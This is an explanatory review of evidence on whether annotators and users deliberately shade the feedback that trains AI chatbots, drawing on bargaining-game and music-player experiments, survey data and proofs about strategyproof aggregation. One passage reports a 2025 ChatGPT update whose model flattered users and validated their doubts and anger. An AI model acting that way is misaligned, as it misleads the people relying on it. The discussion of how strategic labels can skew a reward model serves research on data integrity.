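# Do annotators and users deliberately shade the feedback that trains AI? The evidence

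## What deliberate shading is and what else can look like it

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and visitors to public websites vote on which model did better. Shading means reporting something other than one's own judgement in order to change what the system learns. Some of the people giving feedback care how the finished system will behave, so they may have a reason to shade it, such as pushing a chatbot towards their own politics or away from a habit that annoys them.

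In theory, people are tempted to shade their feedback. It is hard to tell whether they do, because a deliberately shaded label looks just like several kinds of honest or careless label.

### How feedback reaches a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect preference labels, each of which records which of two or more answers a person chose as better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. The usual formula for the fitting step dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

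P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, so every label slightly affects the result.

Professional annotators (people paid to label or compare AI outputs) supply most of the labels for the best-known models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A laboratory typically hires a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the labels in weekly batches. Annotators often rate how much better one answer is than another, and some scales allow ties. Many developers then discard the size of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred.

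*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of this kind, with about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team averaged the three labels that agreed best, but discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart.

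Ordinary users give less detailed feedback than annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT, in which the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This could happen even if every user rated sincerely.

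In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one, so the team raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10 per cent. With so few people clicking, each heart had a good deal of influence on the reward model. The version of the chatbot trained hardest on this signal drew 28 per cent more hearts in a live test.

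Public votes are the remaining channel. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models and asks for a vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes "directly shape the model rankings", only votes cast before the names appear count, and the company shares de-identified conversations with model providers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The experiment did not separate the effect of the votes from that of the other Arena data, but it means that what people do on a leaderboard can affect a model trained on the data.

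### The counterfactual test

A label is shaded if the person would have given a different one had they believed that it would have no effect on the system.

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers on gun control, one leaning mildly towards stricter laws and the other mildly against them. She finds them equally accurate, clear and fair, and could hardly choose between them, but she marks the first as far better. Now suppose her supervisor had told her beforehand that this was a practice batch that would be deleted. If she would then have recorded a tie, and the difference comes from her wish for the chatbot to favour gun control, she has shaded her feedback. If she would still have marked the first answer as far better, something else explains the label.

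If the scale allows a tie, a rater who thinks the two answers are equal departs from her judgement by marking any preference. The scale that Wang and colleagues used forces her to choose a side, so "slightly better" reveals nothing about her motives and only "much better" is suspicious. The effect of her exaggeration also depends on the other raters. If two colleagues have each marked the same answer as slightly better, her "much better" raises the average from 1 to 1.67, which rounds to 2. If one of them slightly preferred the other answer, the three labels span four points and the pair drops out of the data. Where developers keep only the winner, "much better" has the same effect as "slightly better", so she gains nothing from exaggerating beyond the win.

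The test depends on what the rater believes about how the feedback is used, whether or not that belief is true. A user who thinks a thumbs-down retrains the model can shade even if the company never looks at the click, but an annotator who has no idea where her labels go can't shade them.

The test can pick out labels that were not shaded, because people may read more carefully and judge better when they think their work matters. That is why the definition includes a purpose as well as a difference. The test can also miss deliberate shading. A rater may want to move the model and also enjoy cheering for her side. She would give the same label in the practice batch just for the enjoyment, so the test would not detect her attempt to move the model.

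Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define deliberate shading formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they prove that existing RLHF methods can reward misreporting. Each labeller has a true reward function, which assigns a value to every answer. A truthful labeller chooses between answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from that function. A strategic labeller chooses as though she had a different reward function, picked because the model trained on those labels will suit her better. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the definition to the whole process that generates a person's labels. They argue that applying it to single labels would make manipulation hard to distinguish from the correction of noise after the fact.

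Under the formula, a truthful person who values two answers equally picks either one half the time, so a single choice by the gun-control rater proves nothing. Over ten such pairs, she would pick the pro-control answer every time only about once in a thousand attempts. A long run in one direction is therefore unlikely to come from indifference and chance, but she may sincerely think the pro-control answers are better.

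### Rival explanations for the same label

A rater may depart from the majority because he sincerely judges the item differently. This sincere disagreement is the most important alternative explanation to deliberate shading, and probably the most common. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives three sources for it. The task may be vague. For example, an annotator can reasonably tag "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." as a place or as a government. The item may lack context, since whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it. Or the annotators may differ in background, experience and mood, and reach different judgements that are all valid. Our rater's colleague may find the pro-control answer far better because he thinks the other one plays down deaths.

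Low-effort labels are given with little or no attention to the item, usually to save time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random disagreement, which comes from passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, which comes from stable biases or an ambiguous codebook. The division is useful but imperfect, because low effort can also produce systematic disagreement, as when a bored annotator always clicks the left-hand answer.

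Trolling is false or abusive input given for amusement or harm, with no settled aim for what the system should learn. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", and they kept adversarial examples in their training data, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. Expressive responding is closer to shading. The rater shows support for a side by giving an answer she does not believe, but she is not trying to influence what a model learns from it.

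Other people have no firm opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes non-attitudes, where an annotator has no preference but answers because the task requires it, from preferences that the annotator constructs on the spot.

Following instructions can also look like deliberate shading, and it is easy to overlook. An annotator may mark one answer as far better because a trainer told her to avoid neutral ratings. Wang and colleagues found that labels from one vendor, Scale AI, clustered around "better" in either direction, while labels from another, Translated, clustered near the middle. They suggest that Scale AI might have trained its annotators, openly or otherwise, to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's batch might have come from easier prompts on which the answers differed less. The data don't show which explanation is right. Lambert's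 *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists it as an open question in the field whether annotators follow instructions or their own values.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If the rater believes the label will train nothing | If the same pair comes back later | Where the odd labels fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | She reports her real view | Same label, while her aim lasts | On items that bear on her aim, in one direction |
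| Sincere disagreement | No change | Usually the same label | On items that touch her values or experience, in one direction |
| Low effort | No change, or even less care | Varies, unless she clicks by position | On all topics, more when she is tired or hurried |
| Trolling | Depends on whether the fun lay in doing damage | Varies | Anywhere, including items on which no side has a stake |
| Expressive responding | No change, if she can still show her colours | Same label | On items that mention a side |
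| Unstable opinion | No more change than on any second asking | Often a different label | On close, unfamiliar or ambiguous items |
| Obedience | No change | Same label, under the same instructions | Across everyone with the same trainer or guidelines |

The rows for shading and sincere disagreement are nearly the same except in the first column. Ordinary labelling data contain only what the other two columns describe, so a dataset can show that gun-control supporters consistently favour pro-control answers across hundreds of items without giving any reason to prefer one explanation over the other. To tell them apart, researchers need a change in what raters believe about how their labels will be used, or some other way to learn what raters really think.

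The usual quality checks do not help much either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes repeating items across sessions and varying their wording, then using only the responses that pass these checks as training signal. Someone who consistently shades their feedback toward the same aim would pass both. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering when annotators did not follow instructions, and clearer instructions when labels depend on unstated values. Retraining does little when an annotator understood the instructions and chose not to follow them.

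### Extension, evidence and authority

What counts as an annotator's "own judgement" depends on what the developers asked her to judge, and they are often unclear about that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator can play.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Designers who use annotators this way may overrule them at will. In the evidence role, annotators supply independent information about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people find this offensive?), so the designers have reason to listen even when they disagree.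 In the authority role, annotators act as a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers to some degree because of whom the annotators represent, whether or not those choices match any correct answer.

Suppose the gun-control rater marks the first answer as far better because she thinks chatbots ought to support stricter laws. If her job is extension, that is a fault unless the designers also want chatbots to support stricter laws. If her job is to give evidence about which answer gets the crime figures right, it is a worse fault, because her label now looks like information about the figures. If she is there as one member of a sample of public opinion, the developers want to measure her values, and only the exaggeration does harm.

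Some questions give annotators the authority to vote on how the system should behave. One of Coyne's examples is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" An annotator who answers by thinking about what the system should do has followed the instructions. If she reports what she actually wants, she also passes the counterfactual test, because she would want the same thing even if her answer were discarded. She can still shade her answer by overstating how strongly she wants it.

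Coyne recommends the authority role for politically controversial topics, and gun control is a natural candidate. But the role requires that the annotators form a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgments. An individual annotator doesn't have this authority just because she holds the job. A vendor's workforce, recruited for skills and filtered to remove outliers, meets neither condition, and neither do the self-selected users who click on hearts. So in most current systems, a rater who answers according to her own values does so without that authority.

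Annotators may not know whose standards the designers want them to apply. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that such wording leaves open whether to apply company policy, public standards or one's own conscience. Two honest people can read it differently, and an annotator who thinks she is being asked for her own views will look like a manipulator to designers who wanted her to apply theirs. Coyne's argument is philosophical, and Coyne leaves it to further experiments to show how much the wording of instructions changes what annotators do.

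### What different kinds of evidence can show

The easiest claim to support is that people *can* shade their feedback. An experimenter can pay participants according to the final group rating and see whether they work out that exaggerating earns them more. If they do, they understand the incentive, but the conditions may be much simpler than in a real labelling job.

Showing that people *do* shade their feedback without such prompting requires an experiment closer to the counterfactual test. The researcher tells one random group that its choices will train an AI system, doesn't tell the other group this, and compares their labels. A gap between the groups shows that the belief changed behaviour on average, though the researcher must still rule out that the first group just tried harder. First-hand accounts and reported campaigns, if true, show that particular people acted on the motive outside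 the laboratory, but not how common such people are.

Estimating how many annotators and users deliberately shade their feedback is harder. Labelling studies and chatbot logs cover many real annotators and users, so they can supply the denominator for a rate, but they record clicks, not motives. A link between raters' politics and their labels, for example, fits sincere disagreement at least as well as deliberate shading. A credible rate would need a fair sample of real annotators or users and a way to separate what they reported from what they thought.

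A developer could test whether shading changes a model by training the same model with and without the suspect labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can do great damage to one particular method. The ChatGPT episode shows that user clicks can help change a product used by millions of people, though OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone clicked strategically.

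## Experiments in which people are told their choices will train a system

A team at Washington University in St. Louis used a bargaining game to compare people who thought their choices would train an AI with people who were told nothing about training. Researchers at MIT and Columbia did something similar with a music player. In both cases, people behaved differently when they thought a system was learning from them. But nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot's answers, and it takes some care to judge how much of the result would apply to those ratings.

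### Paying to make a machine fair

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or refuse it, and if they refuse, neither player gets anything. People tend to refuse offers below about 30 per cent of the total, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

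Every participant played the responder for 24 rounds. Half the offers came from a human partner and half from an AI, and they ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI and that they would meet this AI in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In each round, this group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 participants heard nothing about training.

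The people who thought they were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers, and accepted fair ones about as often as everyone else. Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates on a chart and report the comparison as a test statistic (t = 2.62, p = 0.01) rather than as percentages. Given the group sizes, the gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation. This is a modest effect, and many people in the comparison group refused more unfair offers than many people in the training group.

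Refusing an offer cost participants very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in it, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If each amount came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer earned about 5 cents less on average than someone who accepted them all. The base pay was about 85 cents for six minutes' work.

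Participants might have made even these small refusals to earn more later. The bonus rate was due to rise to 15 per cent in the follow-up session, so a participant who taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 would collect 75 cents instead of 30 on a round that counted. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with 339 new recruits and added a group who were told that their responses would train an AI that only other people would face. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves (t = −0.39, p = 0.69), and both groups refused clearly more often than people who were told nothing about training. The gaps were also bigger than in the earlier run, at roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation for those training an AI for themselves and 0.7 for those training one for others. Both training groups also refused some offers that the researchers had classed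 as fair, mainly those of $4, so some participants seem to have considered only offers closer to an even split fair.

Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest may still have played a part, since people may have trained the AI to treat strangers well in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them. They suggest running the game with no later session, so that participants could not hope to benefit. They also note that people generally accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so people who will sacrifice 15 cents may not sacrifice $15.

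The same team later reported five experiments with the game in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's summary, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who thought they were training an AI to make offers again shifted towards demanding fair ones, whether or not they could benefit directly. The summary puts the price of fairness at "a few bucks". That fits the sums in the game, but players in the 2023 experiments actually lost only cents.

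The basic effect therefore looks solid for this game, although all the evidence for it comes from one laboratory.

### Why the players refused

It is much less clear why people did it. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies. Kool, the psychologist on the team, told WashU that the training notice may simply have brought out people's ordinary dislike of unfair offers, and that they may not have thought much about what the AI would do later.

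The picture of the webcam may also have influenced people's choices, since someone who feels watched may behave better for that reason alone. A comparison group that saw the same picture with the words "recorded for research" would have helped to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that one's choices will train a system, but the 2023 experiments had no such group.

Later work suggests that knowing their choices will train an AI is not enough by itself to change how people behave. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, some participants could choose whether to let their choices train an AI, and whether to read about how their data would train it for future participants. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information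 refused unfair offers more often.

Participants chose whether to read the explanation. Those who chose to read about how an AI will treat future strangers may well have minded unfair offers more to begin with, so part of the gap could have existed before they read it. A further experiment varied the explanation's length. Brief and detailed versions produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour, so a short text seems enough to produce whatever effect the information has.

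Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate calculation from gut reaction by switching the AI's role. The AI had been learning to make offers in the earlier experiments, but in three new ones it was learning to respond to them. Participants were told that it would respond to offers that either they or other participants would make in a follow-up session.

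A player who only wants money should accept every offer in this version. If she accepts $1 out of $10, she earns $1 and teaches the AI that $1 is acceptable. Later, when she is the proposer, she can offer the AI $1 and keep $9. Refusing loses her money now and makes the AI more likely to refuse her low offers later. Participants still refused unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude from this that people lean towards intuition when they train AI.

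Whether this counts against deliberate shading depends on what "deliberate" means. Treiman and colleagues use the word for choices that aim at the greatest personal gain. But a person can also deliberately refuse $1 because she wants to train an AI to insist on fair treatment. Her choice would look the same in the data as that of someone who angrily refuses a low offer without thinking. The experiments count against the idea that people train AI for profit, but they don't show whether people refused on principle or by reflex.

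They also fit awkwardly with Kleine Buening and colleagues' strategic labeller, who calculates which labels will produce the model she wants. The bargaining players either made no such calculation or made one in which fairness outweighed money. Players in the 2023 experiments could hardly have made it accurately, because nobody told them how the AI would learn. It might have been learning to make fair offers, to keep as much as possible for itself or to leave the responder as little as possible, and each would call for different teaching. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew. For example, players told that the AI was learning to maximise its own earnings might refuse even more offers to punish it.

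In the 2024 study, participants could return to play again after being told that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit, but some people may not have believed the new instructions, or may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had done before.

Whatever the reason, shading that persists is harder to detect with the counterfactual test. A rater who has shaded her labels for a month might label a practice batch the same way, even if she knows nobody will use it. It is safer to compare people who are told their choices will train a system with others who are not, before either group has settled into a way of answering.

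### Naive and strategic users

Recommendation systems are a more familiar case, since many people who use Spotify or TikTok know that what they play and like affects later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) built a music player to test whether people act on that knowledge. They began with a model of two kinds of user.

At each step t, the platform recommends an item Z_t. The user responds with some behaviour B_t, such as listening for 50 seconds and clicking "like", and gets an amount of enjoyment U(B_t, Z_t). A naive user does whatever she enjoys most at that moment:

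B_t = argmax_B U(B, Z_t)

Here "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. A strategic user looks ahead over all T steps. She chooses a policy π, which is a rule for responding to recommendations, so as to get the most enjoyment in total:

π = argmax_π E[U(B_1, Z_1) + U(B_2, Z_2) + … + U(B_T, Z_T)]

E is the expected value. The strategic user's problem is harder because later recommendations depend on her earlier behaviour, through whatever algorithm she believes the platform uses.

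Cen and colleagues give the example of a cat video. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a viewer would get 3 units of enjoyment from watching the video and none from skipping it. She believes that if she watches, the next ten videos will all be about cats and worth 1 unit each, but if she skips, they will be a mixture worth 2 units each. A naive viewer considers only the current video and watches it, because 3 is more than 0. A strategic viewer also counts the next ten, so she compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 0 + 20 = 20 and skips a video she would have enjoyed.

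If there is only one step, the two formulas give the same answer, because there are no later recommendations to influence. This gave the researchers two ways to tell strategic users from naive ones. A strategic user should behave differently if her beliefs about the algorithm change or if she learns that more recommendations are coming. Neither should affect a naive user.

The researchers recruited 750 people through an online panel and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very extreme ways. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The music player chose songs at random, whatever the participant did, so that everyone was responding to the same kind of music.

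The researchers told half the participants that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also randomly gave each participant one of three descriptions. Some participants were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and some that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest were told nothing about how it learned, only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

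People told that likes and dislikes counted liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues report this as 1.9 times as many, but the ratio of the two averages is closer to 1.8. People told nothing about the algorithm fell in between, about three songs from either group.

Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and click other controls, such as pause and fast-forward, about 7 more times. They spent less time on each song, as if they were trying to get through as many as possible.

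The evidence for the predictions about listening time was weaker. Someone who thinks listening time counts should stay longer with songs she wants more of and skip the others sooner, which would make her listening times more uneven. The differences went in that direction but were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants may have just been obliging the researchers, since telling people that an algorithm pays attention to the "like" button comes close to asking them to press it. Cen and colleagues have decent evidence against this. People who were told about listening time used the "like" button less, even though their instructions did not mention the button. The promise of recommendations led to more clicks on pause and fast-forward, which participants had no reason to think the researchers were counting. The promise also affected people who had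 been told nothing about how the algorithm worked.

This reply addresses obedience better than enthusiasm. People who are about to get their own recommendations may simply find the task more interesting and click on everything more often. Frequent users of music services responded to the promise with 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. Strategic users with more to gain would be expected to respond this way, but so would music lovers who were enjoying the task more.

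Another result, which Cen and colleagues themselves call surprising, is harder to reconcile with the strategic model. If people were clicking "like" to get better songs, being told that likes counted should have had the most effect on those who were going to get songs. The researchers found no strong evidence of this on any of their measures. They suggest that people who expect recommendations rely on likes whatever they have been told, because they have learned from other services that likes work. Many participants may also have just wanted the algorithm to get things right, whether it was learning about them or about the general public. If so, the finding is more relevant to annotators, who mostly train systems for other people, and it is consistent with the bargaining players' willingness to pay to train an AI they would never meet.

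### Likes that people do not mean

People can click "like" or "dislike" more often without misreporting their opinions. Suppose a participant normally reacts to one song in three but, after learning that likes count, reacts honestly to two in three. In the model she is a strategic user, but she has not shaded her feedback. The main measure in the music experiment adds likes and dislikes together, and the researchers had no separate record of what participants thought of the songs, so they could not tell whether any of the extra clicks were false.

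Extra clicks can change what a model learns even when they are all honest. Where hearts are as rare as in Han and colleagues' data, if a notice about training led one type of person to give twice as many, the model would shift towards that type's tastes.

The evidence for insincere clicks is self-reported. When Cen and colleagues asked participants after the listening sessions, nearly half said they had tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the services they normally use. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many more of them, and others kept several accounts for different moods or browsed in a private window. Just over half (53 per cent) said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between the two sessions of the experiment.

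The question about talking and hiding gave examples of both and came at the end of a study about how algorithms learn, so it probably drew more positive answers than a neutral question would have. Many participants still said that they did neither and that they did not want to manipulate their algorithm.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, got a somewhat higher figure when they surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about TikTok. Nearly 60 per cent said they actively tried to influence what TikTok would show them later. One respondent clicked "like" on things they did not like, such as animal videos and comedy when their feed was getting too dark. Another watched videos from the right category to the end, "even if I am not interested in that particular video", and skipped videos from the wrong ones. Others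 hid an interest from TikTok, including one who was keen on religion but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous.

The person with the animal videos was lying if a like means "I enjoyed this", but not if it means "show me more of this". Platforms rarely say which they intend. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is just as ambiguous, since a user might click it to say that the answer was good or to ask for more answers like it. A user may think an answer is good without wanting more like it, or the reverse.

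Haupt and colleagues also modeled what could happen if many people behaved like this. In their model, a platform recommends content to a new user based on what she has already consumed. If the platform assumes her choices reflect her true tastes, she does best by exaggerating whatever distinguishes her from people with other tastes. Someone with unusual interests will watch more niche content than she wants, including videos that bore her. She may also skip popular videos she would enjoy, so that the platform doesn't classify her as a typical viewer. This behavior can leave users worse off overall.

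The model assumes that the platform and the user both want her to get content she likes. So people can have a reason to send false signals even when they share the system's goal. They may exaggerate to make their preferences clear. Haupt and colleagues relate their model to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theory of how a person can teach a machine her goals through her actions. Engineers who expect this kind of teaching can design an algorithm that allows for the exaggeration. If the algorithm instead treats the user's choices as ordinary behaviour, it will learn the exaggeration too.

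One remedy they propose is an automatic private mode, in which people could watch something without affecting their recommendations. One survey respondent had wished for almost exactly that. It would remove the reason to avoid videos people enjoy, but it wouldn't address their clicking "like" on videos they don't enjoy.

### From offers and playlists to chatbot answers

The bargaining players never gave an opinion that could be true or false. A player who refuses $2 only when she thinks an AI is learning from her may consider $2 unfair in either case. Without the notice, she accepts it for the sake of 10 cents, and with the notice she has one more reason to refuse. Treiman and colleagues treat the comparison group's choices as the baseline and the training group's as a departure from it. One could just as well say that the notice led her to act on a view of fairness she had been setting aside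 for the money.

The gun-control rater is in a different position because her label contradicts her own opinion of the answers. An experiment closer to her case would ask people to rate how fair each offer is and tell half of them that their ratings will train an AI. If that half gave different ratings, it would be harder to explain the difference as people acting on a view they already held, although some of it might still come from thinking more carefully.

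People on TikTok mostly train their own feeds, and they can see the effect of a few clicks within minutes. A chatbot annotator has far less influence. In Wang and colleagues' collection, the average annotator contributed fewer than one in every 6,000 labels, and may never use a model trained on those labels. This is a good reason to expect less shading from annotators than from TikTok users, at least if annotators think about how little difference they make.

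In the bargaining game, people gave up money to train an AI for others, though for all they knew their choices would have little effect on it. This suggests that people may not think much about how large their effect will be. Annotators who shade their labels lose no money unless someone notices. But a paid annotator who keeps disagreeing with colleagues can lose her job, a risk that nobody in the experiments faced.

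Nearly everyone who changed their behaviour in the bargaining game seems to have wanted fairer offers, so the change showed up in the group average. On a subject like gun control, some raters would push a chatbot one way and some the other. If the two sides were equally large and equally determined, telling raters that their feedback would train the chatbot could make all of them exaggerate without changing the average. An experiment on political answers would have to record which side people were on beforehand and analyse each side separately. Treiman told WashU that the wish for fairness was encouraging, but added that "other people might have different agendas".

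Most of the participants who opted in without reading the details of the training behaved as though they had not been told about it. Many users who click a thumbs-up probably know just as little about how their feedback is used. Paid annotators are more like the participants who read the details, because they know their job is to train an AI. If that knowledge changes their labels, it does so from the first day, so the developer has no earlier labels for comparison.

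## Experiments on misreporting when ratings are averaged or paid for

The way developers combine annotators' labels affects what each annotator could gain by misreporting. Economists have studied this with laboratory games in which they assign each player a preference and pay her more the closer the group's decision comes to it. Because they know each player's preference, they can count the false reports, which was not possible in the music experiment.

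### What one rater can gain

Suppose five people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and their true scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5.2. The last rater wants the final score to be as close to 8 as possible, so she reports 10, and the mean rises to 5.6. The median, the middle score when all five are in order, is 5 whether she reports 8 or 10. She could move the median only by reporting less than 5, and that would take it further from 8.

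An aggregation rule turns many people's reports into one result. It is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Unlike the mean, the median is strategyproof here, because the raters are choosing a single number and each wants it as close as possible to her own score.

The other raters can exaggerate too. When the scores are averaged, the two lowest raters would report 0 and the two highest 10. If the middle rater reports her true 5, the mean is 5, which is what she wants, and none of the other four can move it closer to their own true score by changing their report. The final score has hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice the exaggeration. But the individual reports now suggest that people either loved or hated the answer, when four of the five true scores were within three points of each other.

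Annotators who can only pick the better of two answers can still exaggerate a preference by picking the kind they favor more consistently than they honestly would. Suppose five annotators each compare 100 pairs of answers, one blunt and one tactful. Four have no preference and choose the tactful answer half the time. The fifth values tact by one point, so under the Bradley–Terry formula she would honestly choose the tactful answer about 73 times. The tactful answers then win 273 of the 500 comparisons, and a reward model fitted to all the labels scores them about 0.18 points higher than the blunt ones. If she chooses the tactful answer every time, they win 300 and the lead rises to about 0.41. In this simple case, the fitted lead depends only on the average rate at which people choose tact, so she can shift it much as she could shift a mean rating.

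### What the proofs cover

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two methods of training a model on labels from people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to maximise the average benefit across labellers, using cautious estimates of what each one wants. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to maximise the benefit to the labeller who benefits least. The researchers prove that neither method is strategyproof, so under either one a labeller can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

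The example for Pessimistic Social Welfare has two labellers and two possible answers. Each answer has two features, which we can call friendliness and caution. Labeller 1 cares only about friendliness and labeller 2 only about caution.

| Answer | Friendliness | Caution | Total benefit, both truthful | Total benefit if labeller 1 claims to dislike caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
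| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 |

If both labellers are truthful, the method picks answer A. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes friendliness, answer A appears to give her no benefit, and the method picks B. Her real benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while labeller 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. To do this with preference labels, she would have to choose the less cautious of any two equally friendly answers, even though she has no real preference between them.

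Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the model trained by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeller strongly disagrees with all the others and greatly overstates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. This gives her so much influence that the average benefit falls close to zero.

This result is a theoretical worst case, and no human labellers took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the features and preferences to make the damage as large as possible, and they assumed there were enough labels to estimate everyone's reported preferences accurately. The proof shows that the method offers no protection in principle, but it is not evidence that anyone has found such a feature or would know how to use it.

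In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers delivers at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a fifth with five labellers. The proof treats training as a kind of election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This theorem implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either rule can do badly, because the other voters may hate what that voter likes, and the two options may be worthless to everyone.

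This result doesn't apply to the median in the rating example because everyone's preferences run along a single scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to training by estimating how much weight each labeller gives to each feature, then taking the median weight for each feature, with a cautious allowance for error. They prove that the limit on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels she gives, so quadrupling her labels halves the limit. They also have to assume that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others.

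The guarantee would mean little for a dataset like Wang and colleagues', in which annotators averaged roughly 20 to 30 labels each. That is far too few to estimate how much weight one person gives to each of the many features of a chatbot's answers.

### Averages in the laboratory

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested whether people exaggerate their votes when the votes are averaged. Participants voted on how much of a public good to provide, and the group's decision was the mean of the votes. Existing theories disagreed about how much people would exaggerate. Clemens Puppe and Jana Rollmann, economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, later reported that their results agreed with Marchese and Montefiori's. People vote for extremes when they can easily see that this is their best move.

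In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 people, mostly students, divide 100 units of money among three public projects in groups of five. Each player had an assigned favourite division. Players earned €2 in a round if the group's result matched their favourite exactly, but only €1.05 if it was off by four units in total, such as two too many for one project and two too few for another. The researchers combined votes using the mean in half the groups and a version of the median in the other half, and players knew which rule applied to their group.

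When votes were averaged, only 5.7 per cent matched the player's true favourite, excluding one position in which honesty was the best strategy. About 36 per cent were exactly the exaggeration that theory predicts, which usually meant giving everything to one project, and 49 per cent were either exact or close. Many of the rest were neither honest nor well calculated.

Players also learned to exaggerate. When they knew only their own preferences, 21 per cent of votes were honest in the first of five rounds and 2 per cent in the last. Honest votes were rarer overall when players could see what everyone else in the group wanted. Players without that information could still work out a good deal from the group's result, which they saw after each round. If a player gave 100 units to a project and the average came out at 30, the other four must have given it 50 between them, an average of 12.5 each.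 She would then know whether to overstate or understate her preference for that project in the next round.

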